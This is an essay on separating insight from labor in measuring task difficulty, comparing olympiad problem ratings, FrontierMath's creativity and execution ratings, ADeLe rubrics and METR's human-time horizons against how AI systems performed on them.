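The solutions to problems 2, 4 and 6 are about the same length, but 18 contestants solved problem 4 and only three solved problem 6. Page counts are a crude measure of labor, because Chen's notes include remarks and, for problems 3 and 5, alternative arguments, and leave out everything a contestant tries before finding the solution. But no reasonable correction would make problem 6's solution several times as long as problem 4's.

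Problem 6 defines a sequence that starts with any whole number above 1. Each new term is the smallest larger number that shares a prime factor with every earlier term. Contestants have to prove that the gaps between terms eventually repeat, whatever the starting number. Starting from 15, the sequence begins 15, 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42, 45. It contains every number from 15 upward that is divisible by 6, 10 or 15, so the pattern of gaps repeats each time the numbers increase by 30. The idea is that only small primes matter. The factor of 7 in 42 makes no difference here, because every later term must share a factor of 2 or 3 with 18 and therefore shares that factor with 42 too. Showing that large primes never matter takes about half a page, and Chen describes the rest of the proof as bookkeeping.

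Problem 1 also depends on one idea. A move replaces two numbers on a blackboard with their greatest common divisor and with their least common multiple divided by that divisor. Contestants have to show that the final result doesn't depend on the order of the moves. The idea is to look at one prime at a time and notice that the moves work like Euclid's algorithm, which every contestant knows. Both problems have short solutions once the solver has the idea, but far more people find the idea for problem 1.

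The gap was even wider in the 2025 contest. According to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025), problem 6 stumped 569 of the 630 contestants.

The natural experiment is flawed because contestants divide four and a half hours among three problems, so a hard second problem can use up the time for the third. Chen (2025), in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, suspects that this happened in 2017, when the average score out of 7 was 2.304 on problem 2 and 0.042 on problem 3, though Chen considers the two equally hard. Chen solved problem 3 without paper in a shopping mall, and many of Chen's students solved it when given it alone. Generous partial credit also raised the scores on problem 2. In 2026, only five of the 24 contestants solved problem 2, so some contestants may have had little time left for the stick problem.

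### Two scales of difficulty

Coaches and students use two scales to compare contest problems, and both mix ideas with labor. The older one is *Competition ratings*, on the wiki of Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), an American company that prepares students for contests. Its ratings run from 1, for beginners' questions, to 10, for historically hard problems, and mostly cover groups of problems, such as the last three on a particular exam. Contributors are supposed to give more weight to problem solving than to technical skill. But the description of level 7 mentions technical knowledge, and level 10 includes problems that are too long and tedious for contests.

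The Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS) is finer because Chen rates each problem separately, from 0 to 60 in steps of five. A rating of 5 is very easy by IMO standards, 25 is medium, and 50 is "brutal," which usually means fewer than about five contestants solve the problem.

Chen deliberately counts details towards difficulty. Problem 4 of the 2012 IMO has no deep idea, but Chen rates it 15 because its cases are slow to work through and easy to get wrong. Chen also calls it a common mistake to judge a problem by the length of its solution, but when a solution is short enough, somebody in the room tends to find it, however tricky it is. Lorge and Solomon's formula for groups predicts the same thing, since when hundreds of contestants search separately, at least one is likely to succeed even if each has only a small chance. At the top of the scale, length is usually the main reason for the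 rating, and most problems rated 55 or 60 have solutions too long to work out during the exam.

Chen now regrets the scale. In *MOHS was a mistake*, Chen, writing as vEnhance (2024), describes students who confidently guess that 75% of contestants solved a problem and are completely wrong. Chen attributes this to ego, since missing an "easy" problem is embarrassing. The post recommends instead asking which step of a problem is hardest. That question also separates insight from labor better than a rating does, because a problem that needs a clever observation and one that needs three hours of careful casework can both be rated 15.

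### How far AI systems had climbed in 2025

Epoch AI merged the two scales and looked up how AI systems had done at each level on contests from 2025, to reduce the risk that the systems had seen the problems in training. It used the IMO and two American contests, the AIME, which requires numerical answers, and the harder USAMO, which requires full proofs.

| Combined rating | Problems | Best AI results in 2025 |
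|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | AIME, problems 1–13 | Several models above 95% |
| 6 | AIME, problems 14–15 | GPT-5 at 69% |
| 7 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 5–15 | Each tested problem solved at least once |
| 8 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 20–35 | All four problems solved by some system |
| 9 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 40–50 | Neither problem solved |

AI systems broadly solved problems in order of how hard people find them. The results for levels 8 and 9 rest on only six problems, so Epoch AI added one at each level from the 2024 IMO. The public version of Google's Deep Think failed both in all ten attempts. Epoch AI concluded that systems had nearly mastered level 8, but the failure on the added level 8 problem suggests that they still could not solve some problems at that level.

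The best-known results come from July 2025, when Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved problems 1 to 5 of that year's IMO. Both models missed problem 6 and scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal according to the IMO's *Results*. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), OpenAI's model followed the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or other tools. The IMO certified Google's result, while OpenAI ran its own test.

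Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) went through the problems one by one:

| Problem | Subject | MOHS | What it takes for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | A single insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | The obvious approach |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | A straightforward approach with many cases |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | The obvious approach |
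| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long solution |

The title refers to a gap in the difficulty ratings. Five problems were rated 25 or less, and problem 6 was rated 50. Systems had already solved a USAMO problem rated 30, so the first five showed little new, while problem 6 was far harder than anything a system had solved before. The naive answer to problem 6 is 4,048, but the true answer is much lower, and no language model found it, let alone proved it. The problem needed both rare ideas and many steps, so this failure cannot show which of the two was the obstacle.

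Epoch AI saw the gold medals mainly as progress in reliability. Each system had one chance to submit, and neither left a logical gap in any of its five proofs. This view fits a result from a UCLA professor, who reported gold-medal performance from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, by adding software around the model without further training. If that is right, the model could already find the ideas, and the software mainly helped it turn them into complete proofs.

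### Where people and models disagree

Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO was the easiest for people, but none of the public models tested on *MathArena*, a benchmark that uses new contests, solved it in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3, the hardest of the first five, in at least one of four tries. By contrast, of the 12 contestants on the teams that finished 38th and 42nd, ten got full marks on problem 1 and only one did on problem 3.

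Problem 1 involves covering a triangle of points with straight lines. A person can see that when the triangle is large enough, one of the lines must run along a side. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, so only the smallest case needs to be solved. Chen explains this reduction in one sentence, while the Google and OpenAI models took paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion. Epoch AI suspects that the models lack the spatial intuition to see it directly and needed extra thinking time to find another way. The models did a good deal of routine work where a person needs one insight, so how much a problem depends on insight rather than labor can vary with the kind of solver.

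Problem 3 is the opposite kind of problem. It concerns functions that satisfy a divisibility condition for every pair of positive whole numbers. The natural way to start is to substitute particular numbers, especially primes, into the condition, which leads to the solution after about five steps. Language models had been good at such problems for some time.

The 2024 contest results also did not follow the order of difficulty. Two specialized systems from Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems. AlphaProof solved one that Chen rates 40 but failed one that Chen rates 35. Epoch AI's writer thinks that the problem it failed requires something like creativity, and that the solution to the harder one was not very insightful.

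Subject accounts for these exceptions better than length does. Both problems that the Google DeepMind systems missed in 2024 were combinatorics, as was the one that every system missed in 2025, and the easy problem that defeated the public models was partly combinatorics. Combinatorics problems often need a construction or a way of looking at the problem that no standard technique supplies. But people find them hard too. Combinatorics makes up about a quarter of the IMO problems from 2000 to 2024, but half of the 16 that Chen rates 45 or higher. With so few problems, it is hard to tell a special weakness in combinatorics from a general weakness on hard problems. The models' difficulty with problem 1 is the clearest sign of a special weakness, because that problem was easy for people.

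### Perfect scores in 2026

A year later, this weakness no longer limited the best systems. A model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored full marks at the 2026 IMO, Richard Chen reported in the South China Morning Post (*RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants did the same, according to GMA Network. Full marks required solving both the stick problem, a combinatorial game that one of the 24 contestants in the table solved, and the sequence problem, which three of them solved. At least in a contest, then, AI systems can now find ideas that few talented students find in the time available.

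A perfect score doesn't show which problems a model finds harder, so weaker models are more informative. The software company Cline ran eight models on the 2026 IMO problems and had the proofs graded blind. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model with downloadable weights, scored 30 points, one more than it needed for gold. That means it solved at most four problems completely. Cline has published the records of its runs, which researchers could use to check whether the model lost points on the problems with long solutions or on those that need rare ideas.

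### Ideas and calculation in AIME

Results on AIME look less impressive if its problems test careful calculation more than ideas. The exam has 15 problems with whole-number answers, and contestants have an average of 12 minutes for each. The argument is that anyone who has practiced on enough old problems will nearly always see the main idea, and the difficulty is calculating correctly before time runs out. Problems with numerical answers may also be harder to make creative, since people who set contests report struggling to write good ones.

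The results of early 2025 seem to support this. Models such as OpenAI's o3-mini did very well on AIME, but no model did well on the USAMO that March. A few months later, the best public models scored slightly under 40% on the 2025 IMO, according to *MathArena* (2025). GPT-5's remaining mistakes on AIME also look like slips. It failed about three in ten attempts at the hardest problems but solved each of them at least once in four tries, so it can evidently find the ideas they require.

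The gap between AIME and the proof contests has two other explanations. *MathArena* found strong signs that models had seen the 2024 AIME problems during training, which fits the drop in scores that Shojaee and colleagues noticed on the 2025 exam. The formats also differ, since a model can get full marks on AIME with a correct guess or a flawed argument, while IMO graders deduct points for every gap in a proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost points on problems 4 and 5 of the 2025 IMO for what the graders described as relatively minor logical errors. Some of the gap between the contests therefore came from careless proofs, which are closer to a failure of labor than to a lack of ideas.

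The argument about AIME is strongest for well-trained contestants, since the same problems may require insight from a student who has never practiced. The AoPS ratings reflect this mixture, placing the last three AIME problems at the same level as the easier opening problems of the IMO.

### Programming contests

Solve rates vary as much in programming contests as in mathematics. The International Olympiad in Informatics' *Statistics* for the 2020 contest show that 152 contestants (44%) got full marks on the most-solved task, and one did on the least-solved task, counting mushrooms. The average score on counting mushrooms was still about 50%, because a working program earned more points the fewer measurements it used. An ordinary method was enough for a decent score, but full marks needed something very few people thought of. On another task, comparing plants, the average was only 15%, but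 nine contestants got full marks. Counting mushrooms was therefore the easier of the two by average score but the harder by number of full solutions.

LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark from June 2025, comes closer to separating ideas from labor. Medalists from programming olympiads labelled its problems as knowledge-heavy, logic-heavy or observation-heavy. Knowledge-heavy problems call for a standard algorithm or data structure, logic-heavy problems call for careful derivation, and observation-heavy problems depend on noticing something about the situation, after which the program is often short. Models did worse on observation-heavy problems than on the other two kinds. Without outside tools, the best model solved 53% of medium problems on the first try and none of the hard ones.

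These labels are the closest thing contest programming has to a list of problems whose main difficulty is insight, and the results match what Epoch AI saw in mathematics that summer. But the results come from models that are now several generations old, and the perfect IMO scores of 2026 suggest that the weakness has shrunk. The labels also reflect what medalists find hard, which may differ from what models find hard, because a model may replace an observation with a long calculation, as problem 1 of the 2025 IMO shows.

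*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, offers a larger but cruder comparison. It used a small model, GPT-5 mini, to estimate how long users' requests would take an experienced person. To check the estimates, the study also had the model estimate times for 1,000 random problems from Codeforces, a contest website that records how quickly people solve each problem and calculates a difficulty score from who solves it. The estimated times had a correlation of 0.69 with the difficulty scores and 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers.

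The researchers take this as evidence that the estimates can tell simple tasks from complicated ones, which seems fair. The figures are weaker evidence that the estimates can tell length from difficulty. The model was supposed to estimate hands-on working time, yet its estimates followed difficulty at least as closely as actual time. It may have judged how hard a problem looked and converted that into minutes. The five fastest solvers are mostly expert competitors who may see the trick at once, so their times mainly reflect the labor of writing the program. An ordinary programmer's time would include a long search for the idea.

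The most useful correlation would be the one between the difficulty scores and the fastest times, because it would show directly how much of the difficulty is not explained by length. The two published correlations, 0.69 and 0.65, only restrict it to between about −0.1 and almost 1. Codeforces already has the data needed to calculate it.

### What training does to a contest problem

Contest problems need ideas that are new to most contestants but rarely new to mathematics. Chen quotes the coach Arthur Engel, who observed that a problem can go from impossible to trivial if a student has solved a related one in training. Chen immediately solved a geometry problem from the 2005 IMO, having already seen the solution to a similar American problem, and then discovered that students on many top teams had failed it. Chen tries to correct for training by assuming, when rating problems, that contestants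 know certain standard techniques. A problem that is easy with projective geometry and hard without it gets about 15 on Chen's scale.

No such correction exists for AI systems, which may have read nearly every published olympiad solution. Even a new problem may be solvable with a known technique. The solution to the 2026 stick problem uses one of the most common tools in olympiad mathematics, the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, two must share a hole). The rare idea is which quantities to count. A system that has studied many uses of the principle is more likely to see this, as is a well-trained student. This skill is useful, since much of research consists of applying known tools in unfamiliar places, but it makes a high olympiad score weaker evidence that a system can invent new tools.

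Contests also leave out most problems that need a lot of labor. Chen's example of a problem rated 60 is a student research result with a 15-page proof, which no exam could use. Every IMO problem has to be solvable in an afternoon, so the problems can vary widely in how rare an idea they need but only a little in how much work they take. Time horizons computed on contest mathematics therefore put problems of very different difficulty within a range of a few hours.

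Because of this selection, contestants also know that every problem has a short solution, so a contestant who has filled ten pages with algebra can safely conclude that there is a better approach. A researcher working on an open problem can't conclude this, because those ten pages may be the start of the only proof.

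## Expert ratings of how much creativity and how much work a task needs

Measuring solve rates requires many people to attempt the same problem, which is practical at an olympiad but rarely for work that takes days. It is easier to ask an expert to study a task and estimate how hard the key idea is to find and how much work remains once it is found.

### Background, creativity and execution

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, announced a benchmark of hundreds of new mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped to develop. A program can check every answer, which is typically a large number or a more complicated mathematical object. Other mathematicians review each problem, including its difficulty ratings. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* describes three ratings, based on posts by Elliot Glazer, the benchmark's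 main developer:

| Rating | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Background | The mathematics a solver has to know, from advanced high school to research level |
| Creativity | The hours an expert would need to find the key ideas |
| Execution | The hours needed to compute the answer once the expert has the ideas |

The last two ratings split human completion time into time for creativity and time for execution, whereas METR's time horizon uses only their sum. Moving the program to a new database would get about zero hours for creativity and eight for execution, while fixing the wrong total would get nearly eight hours for creativity and ten minutes for execution.

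Hours of searching are still an imperfect measure of insight. Like METR's timings, they can make a rare idea look easy if the rater considers only the experts who find it.

A contest problem shows how much the ratings depend on the solver the rater has in mind. In the problem, a grasshopper jumps among the positive whole numbers and lands on each exactly once. Can its jump lengths also include every positive whole number exactly once?

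The answer is yes, and the route can be built in stages. In each stage, the grasshopper jumps far beyond every number it has visited, then makes a jump of the shortest length it has not yet used. It then jumps far ahead again, and from there back to the smallest number it has missed. Starting from 1, it could visit 10, 11, 30 and 2, with jumps of 9, 1, 19 and 28. The next stage would use the length 2 and visit the number 3. The long jumps can always be longer than any before them, so no number or length repeats, and the grasshopper eventually visits every number and uses every length.

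The problem comes from *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a 2025 essay by a former IMO silver medalist. As a ninth grader, the medalist usually spent about an hour on contest problems of this level. Plausible ratings for a solver like that are high school background, 45 minutes of creativity and 15 minutes of execution. But a FrontierMath contributor who had written training material on the method replied that the problem is easy and very standard. For that expert, the creativity rating might be five minutes, and the execution rating would hardly change.

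### What the ratings predict

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) found that models solved more problems in the lower difficulty tiers. But the tiers run roughly from undergraduate to research mathematics, so a problem in a higher tier may need more knowledge, a rarer idea, more calculation or all three.

Glazer reported that 40% of the problems models had solved by late 2024 were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. The tiers then made up 25%, 50% and 25% of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, so models were about four times as likely to have solved a given Tier 1 problem as a given Tier 3 problem. Glazer added that most of the Tier 3 solutions came from heuristic shortcuts, not from understanding the mathematics.

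A 2025 competition at MIT allows a rough comparison between people and a model, but only for the background rating. Eight teams of strong students and specialists had four and a half hours for 23 FrontierMath problems. OpenAI's o4-mini solved five of them. It solved about half of the eight problems that needed at most undergraduate knowledge, so it solved only about one of the other 15. The average team did about as well as o4-mini on each group. A high background rating seems to predict failure for both people and models, but most of the 15 problems were also in Tier 3, so they probably needed harder ideas too.

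The competition also shows that a problem's tier is a loose guide to its difficulty. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the full benchmark's mix of tiers, o4-mini's estimated score was about 37%, but it scored 19% on the full benchmark itself. The competition had only three Tier 2 problems, and the reweighting made them count for 40% of the score.

Reviewers in 2025 credited some models' FrontierMath results to knowledge and execution. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* took the model's record 29% on Tiers 1–3 as a sign that it was better at solving problems that require deep background knowledge and precise computation. The reviewers did not see it solve the olympiad problems that needed more creativity. Web search also helped ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other system in Epoch AI's October 2025 comparison solved and was the only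 one with a search tool.

These reviews are judgments about transcripts and don't compare the three ratings statistically. It would be simple for a researcher to do that by predicting each model's success from the background, creativity and execution ratings together, then checking how much each rating improves the prediction beyond the other two. Epoch AI is best placed to do this because most of the problems are private.

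The essay on over-updating questions whether a model needs a rare idea to solve a problem with a high rating. In OpenAI's tests, o3-mini with a programming tool solved 32% of FrontierMath and 28% of Tier 3, yet the essay's author could not get it to solve any recent IMO problem. The author concluded that many of the FrontierMath problems were "unexpectedly idea-less" for an AI system. The essay also urges caution because Epoch AI's own tests found a much higher solve rate on Tier 1 than on the other tiers. OpenAI had also given the model far more time to reason than the public version gets.

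### Errors in 42% of the problems

All the results so far came from a version of FrontierMath with many faulty problems. Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated from a second round of reviews that about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on June 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it addressed errors in 42% of problems:

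| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Problems removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems remaining | 295 | 43 |

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised every model's score but left the ranking of models broadly similar. The errors therefore affect comparisons between models less than claims about what models cannot do. By October 2025, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once, leaving 125 unsolved. Allowing for errors in 10% of problems, Epoch AI estimated that about 20% of the benchmark was probably out of reach for the models of the time. The revision then corrected or removed 128 problems in those tiers. Models had probably solved some of these, but if most were unsolved, many apparent failures to find an idea were failures to match a wrong answer.

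The errors also matter for the ratings because the reviewers who missed them were also checking difficulty, which is harder to check. A correct proof can expose a wrong answer, but to expose a creativity rating of six hours that should have been two, several experts would have to attempt the problem and record when they found the idea.

The essay on over-updating reports that a formula in FrontierMath's first public sample problem made no sense as written. The essay's author noticed this in five minutes, but apparently nobody had told the problem's author in the four months since it was published.

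### Eighteen scales and a language model

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaced individual judgments of difficulty with detailed written instructions. Each of its 18 rubrics covers one kind of demand. Eleven concern cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five concern knowledge of particular fields. The other two, volume and atypicality, cover further things that make a question harder. Each rubric describes levels from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with three example questions per level.

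The researchers used GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, rating each question on every scale and producing 289,944 ratings. They call the resulting collection ADeLe.

Volume is proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs to read and complete the task in ideal conditions. This makes it close to METR's measure of difficulty, but it is only one of 18 scales. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if every sum is right. The exercise has a higher volume than a single addition but needs the same level of quantitative reasoning. A model is more likely to make a mistake somewhere in ten sums than in one, so a test that didn't account for volume would underestimate the model's arithmetic.

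Atypicality is how uncommon a task is, or how unlikely the question is to have already appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet. Zhou and colleagues included it because a model may have memorized a familiar question. But a question can be new without needing an idea. A question asking for the sum of two random twelve-digit numbers has probably never appeared in print, but anyone who can add can answer it.

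The scale closest to insight is conceptualization, learning and abstraction, which covers forming new concepts and drawing analogies. Its levels correlated strongly with those for logical reasoning and for monitoring one's own thinking. Questions that need a new concept and little else must therefore be rare in these benchmarks, so the data provide little evidence of how models handle them.

The researchers plot a model's success rate against the rated level of one demand, using only questions on which no other demand is higher. They then fit a logistic curve and take the level at which the model succeeds half the time as its ability in that area. For knowledge of natural sciences, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3. Unlike in the Rasch model, this number does not depend on which other solvers took the test. Larger models scored higher mainly on knowledge, while models that reason at length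 before answering gained on logical and quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model to predict each AI system's successes from the 18 levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. On questions similar to those in training, these models distinguished successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives, which used the text of the question, but gave considerably more accurate probabilities. On new tasks and new benchmarks, their predictions were substantially better than the alternatives'.

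This is the best evidence that difficulty ratings people can understand also apply to AI systems. But good predictions do not show that each scale measures what its name suggests. Zhou and colleagues expect volume, atypicality and guessability to explain an important share of the predictability, so part of the success may come from knowing which questions are long, familiar or easy to guess. The questions were text only, and nobody has yet shown that the rubrics work for agents that run for hours.

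### Sixteen kinds of mess

METR's labels do cover agents. Kwa and colleagues suspected that task length was not the only thing limiting agents, so two contractors and a researcher labelled the longer tasks for whether each of 16 "messiness" factors was present. The factors include a limited resource, irreversible mistakes, an opponent that exploits weak play, and having no way to check an answer. A task's messiness score is the number of factors it has.

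The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, which is above the range of their data.

Each additional messiness factor lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. If an agent has a 65% chance of succeeding at a task of average messiness, its chance on a task of the same length with four more factors would be about 33%. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not, which is substantial for a checklist of yes-or-no questions.

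Only one of the 16 factors, whether the task is a novel situation, is close to insight. A task counts as novel if an unusual constraint or property causes much of its difficulty, and the task would be easier or more routine without it. The score weights all the factors equally, so the eight-point effect could come mainly from missing feedback and irreversible mistakes, with no contribution from novelty.

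The effect may also be smaller for later models. Kwa and colleagues chose factors they expected to make tasks harder for the agents of the time, and they warn that this probably exaggerates the relationship. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier half and the cleaner half.

### Why a bigger task is not a better one

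Benchmark writers have to decide which kind of difficulty they want before anyone labels it. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) gives advice based on reviewing submissions to Terminal Bench, a benchmark in which agents work mainly by typing commands. Making a task "harder by making it bigger," Bercovich writes, "does not make it better." For instance, asking an agent to extract information from more images adds more of the same work.

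Bercovich argues that real difficulty is conceptual. A good task tests whether the agent can find an approach, think before acting and work out what went wrong. An evaluator learns more when an agent struggles with a problem for thirty minutes than when it waits thirty minutes for a program to compile. Bercovich's ideal task takes two paragraphs to describe and may have a short solution.

Agents also tend to fail long tasks for reasons the tasks weren't meant to test. Bercovich calls one kind of failure clerical, as when an agent writes a dollar sign in a field that should hold only a number. Each additional instruction may also be ambiguous or add a requirement that the tests don't check. An evaluator who sees only a low score could mistake any of these problems for a lack of ability.

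This view is about what Terminal Bench should measure, but an evaluator who wants to know whether agents can work reliably for a long time needs long tasks. Bercovich's favorite task, which is partly labor, requires an agent to install Windows XP inside a simulated computer without using the graphical installer. The agent has to think of building a custom installation disc, but it also has to get dozens of settings right, because any missing or wrong setting brings the installer back and ruins the attempt.

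Terminal Bench also still uses length as a standard. Its current rules exclude any task that an average undergraduate could solve in under a few days.

### Agreement and hindsight

A rating is of little use if it depends on who gives it. Zhou and colleagues had five people apply the rubrics to a sample of questions. On an index where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means ratings as scattered as random ones, their agreement averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the 18 scales. If random ratings use levels 0 to 5 equally often, 0.83 corresponds to a typical spread of about 0.7 levels. The five then reached consensus ratings using the Delphi method, in which raters revise their judgments over several rounds. GPT-4o's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the consensus.

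People and models can therefore apply a good rubric consistently. Experts may agree less on FrontierMath's creativity rating, because they estimate the hours needed to find an idea without example questions to compare with. Consistent raters can also share a mistake. Kwa and colleagues checked time estimates for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by timing people on a few of them. Four problems estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Part of the gap arose because the estimates assumed an engineer who already knew the code, and the people timed did not know it. These estimates covered total time, and the time spent finding an idea is harder to check.

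Another problem with creativity ratings is that the rater usually knows the solution. A reader who has just seen the grasshopper's route cannot easily say how long it would have taken to think of jumping far away first. Metcalfe and Wiebe's students were poor judges of insight problems even before they had seen any solutions.

Bercovich sees a similar problem in tasks submitted to Terminal Bench. People who write a task already know what is wrong with the system, so the solution they submit often goes straight to the repair, and they don't notice that the instructions give an agent no way to discover the fault. Bercovich asks for solutions that include the commands that reveal the problem before the one that fixes it. A similar rule would help with creativity ratings. Raters could try the problem, write down each failed approach, and give a rating before reading the solution. This isn't possible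 for unsolved problems. Epoch AI has a separate set of these, and relies on mathematicians to judge how significant a solution would be (*About FrontierMath*, 2026).

### When the solver is a model

A rating that is accurate for people can be too high or too low for a model. Bercovich points out that a language model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, while a simple interactive program can leave an agent stuck. GPT-5 sometimes opened the text editor nano and then could not use it. A rater would give the log task a high execution rating and would not think to rate the use of the editor.

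The creativity rating can also be wrong for a model. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* found that Grok 4 favored long, low-level calculation and relied on background knowledge, so a problem rated as needing six hours of creativity may need none from the model. The grasshopper problem shows the opposite error. The FrontierMath contributor considered its method standard, but o3-mini got the answer wrong on every reported attempt.

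In one small experiment, Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents and made it messier. They replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names, and stopped telling the solver which report to look in. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned an "AR report," and o1 often searched for exactly those words, found nothing because the report had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely.

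## How well human completion time predicts what AI agents can do

METR bases its case for human completion time on a whole suite of tasks, not on any one task such as that document search. Across the suite, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI agents too.

### The fit in the original study

Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours. They used these to set the lengths of 148 tasks, and researchers estimated the lengths of 21 more. Seven machine learning tasks from RE-Bench were defined as eight hours long. An agent passed one of these if it matched the average score of people who had worked on it for seven to nine hours.

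When the researchers averaged each task's success rate over all the models, the logarithm of human completion time explained a little over 80% of the variation between tasks. Models also tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73, so the tasks seem to have a common order of difficulty. The time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days.

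The 80% figure makes the relation look tighter than it is for any one agent, because averaging over models and repeated runs removes much of the randomness. Part of the fit also comes from a difference between sets of tasks. The tasks under a minute were single steps, and success rates dropped suddenly between these and the longer tasks.

How well human completion time predicts agent performance also depends on which humans are timed. On the issues from METR's own repository, agents did worse than the maintainers' times predicted, but about as well as predicted by the times of contractors, who, like the agents, were new to the code.

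### A curve instead of a straight line

METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount every time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and reanalyzed METR's results on 228 tasks for 26 AI systems. They replaced METR's straight line with a spline, a smooth curve that can be steep at some lengths and flat at others. All the systems share one curve, which cannot slope downward, so longer tasks are never modeled as easier on average.

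The fuller of their two models also gives each task its own latent difficulty:

difficulty of task i = f(log₂ tᵢ) + family effect + task effect

chance of success = σ(αⱼ − β × difficulty of task i)

Here f is the curve, tᵢ is the task's human completion time, αⱼ is the ability of AI system j, and β is a slope that all the systems share. METR's tasks come in 79 families. A task's residual difficulty, the part that human completion time does not predict, is the sum of the family effect, which all tasks in a family share, and the task effect.

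Suppose typical one-hour tasks have a difficulty of 6 on the curve and typical four-hour tasks have a difficulty of 8. A one-hour task belongs to a family that is 0.5 harder than usual, and it is 1.5 harder than the rest of its family. Its difficulty is 8, so its residual is 2, and it is as hard for AI systems as a typical four-hour task.

To test their models, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted them to about four fifths of the families and predicted the results on the rest. The curve predicted better than a straight line on all 12 measures, with or without separate task difficulties. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest systems, the two give nearly the same success rates.

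### From two minutes to thirty

The fitted curve is close to straight except between two and thirty minutes, where it is nearly flat. Under METR's formula with a slope of 0.6, a tenfold increase in task length lowers an agent's success rate from 50% to 12%, whether the increase is from 3 minutes to 30 or from 30 minutes to five hours. On the fitted curve, the first increase lowers the success rate much less than the second.

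A system's horizon can therefore grow quickly within the flat stretch even if the system improves little. Suppose difficulty rises by only 0.2 between 2 and 30 minutes, and by 1 for each doubling of length elsewhere. A system with a 2-minute horizon then needs only 0.2 more ability, on the same scale, to reach 30 minutes. The same gain would lengthen a 4-hour horizon by about 36 minutes. In METR's data, a system with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon had similar chances of success at every task length that Nguyen and Fithian compared.

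They do not explain why the stretch is flat. Errors in the human times would weaken the relation, but they should do so at other lengths too. Perhaps even a two-minute task requires an agent to open files and run commands, which would make the shortest tasks hard for their length. Some of these tasks may also depend on a fact or an idea, and take little time for people who already have it. Human times and success rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

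### What residual difficulty can mean

A task's residual difficulty is how much harder it is for AI systems than its length predicts. A short task that nearly every AI system fails has a large residual, and so would a matchstick puzzle that people solve in eight seconds after seeing one example. A large residual may reflect a need for insight, but everything else that can pass for insight also makes a task hard for its length, including an obscure fact, a vague instruction and a text editor that agents cannot operate.

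Errors in the human times also produce residuals. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. METR found in March that about one in five such estimates differs from the true length by more than a factor of four. If a researcher records an ordinary four-hour task as taking one hour, its residual will be 2, as in the example above.

An insight-bound task can also have no residual. The engineer with the wrong total spent nearly eight hours looking for the cause, and METR counted all of that time. If the task is about as hard for AI systems as other eight-hour tasks, human time has predicted its difficulty accurately. If AI systems find causes like this one more easily than people do, the residual will be negative.

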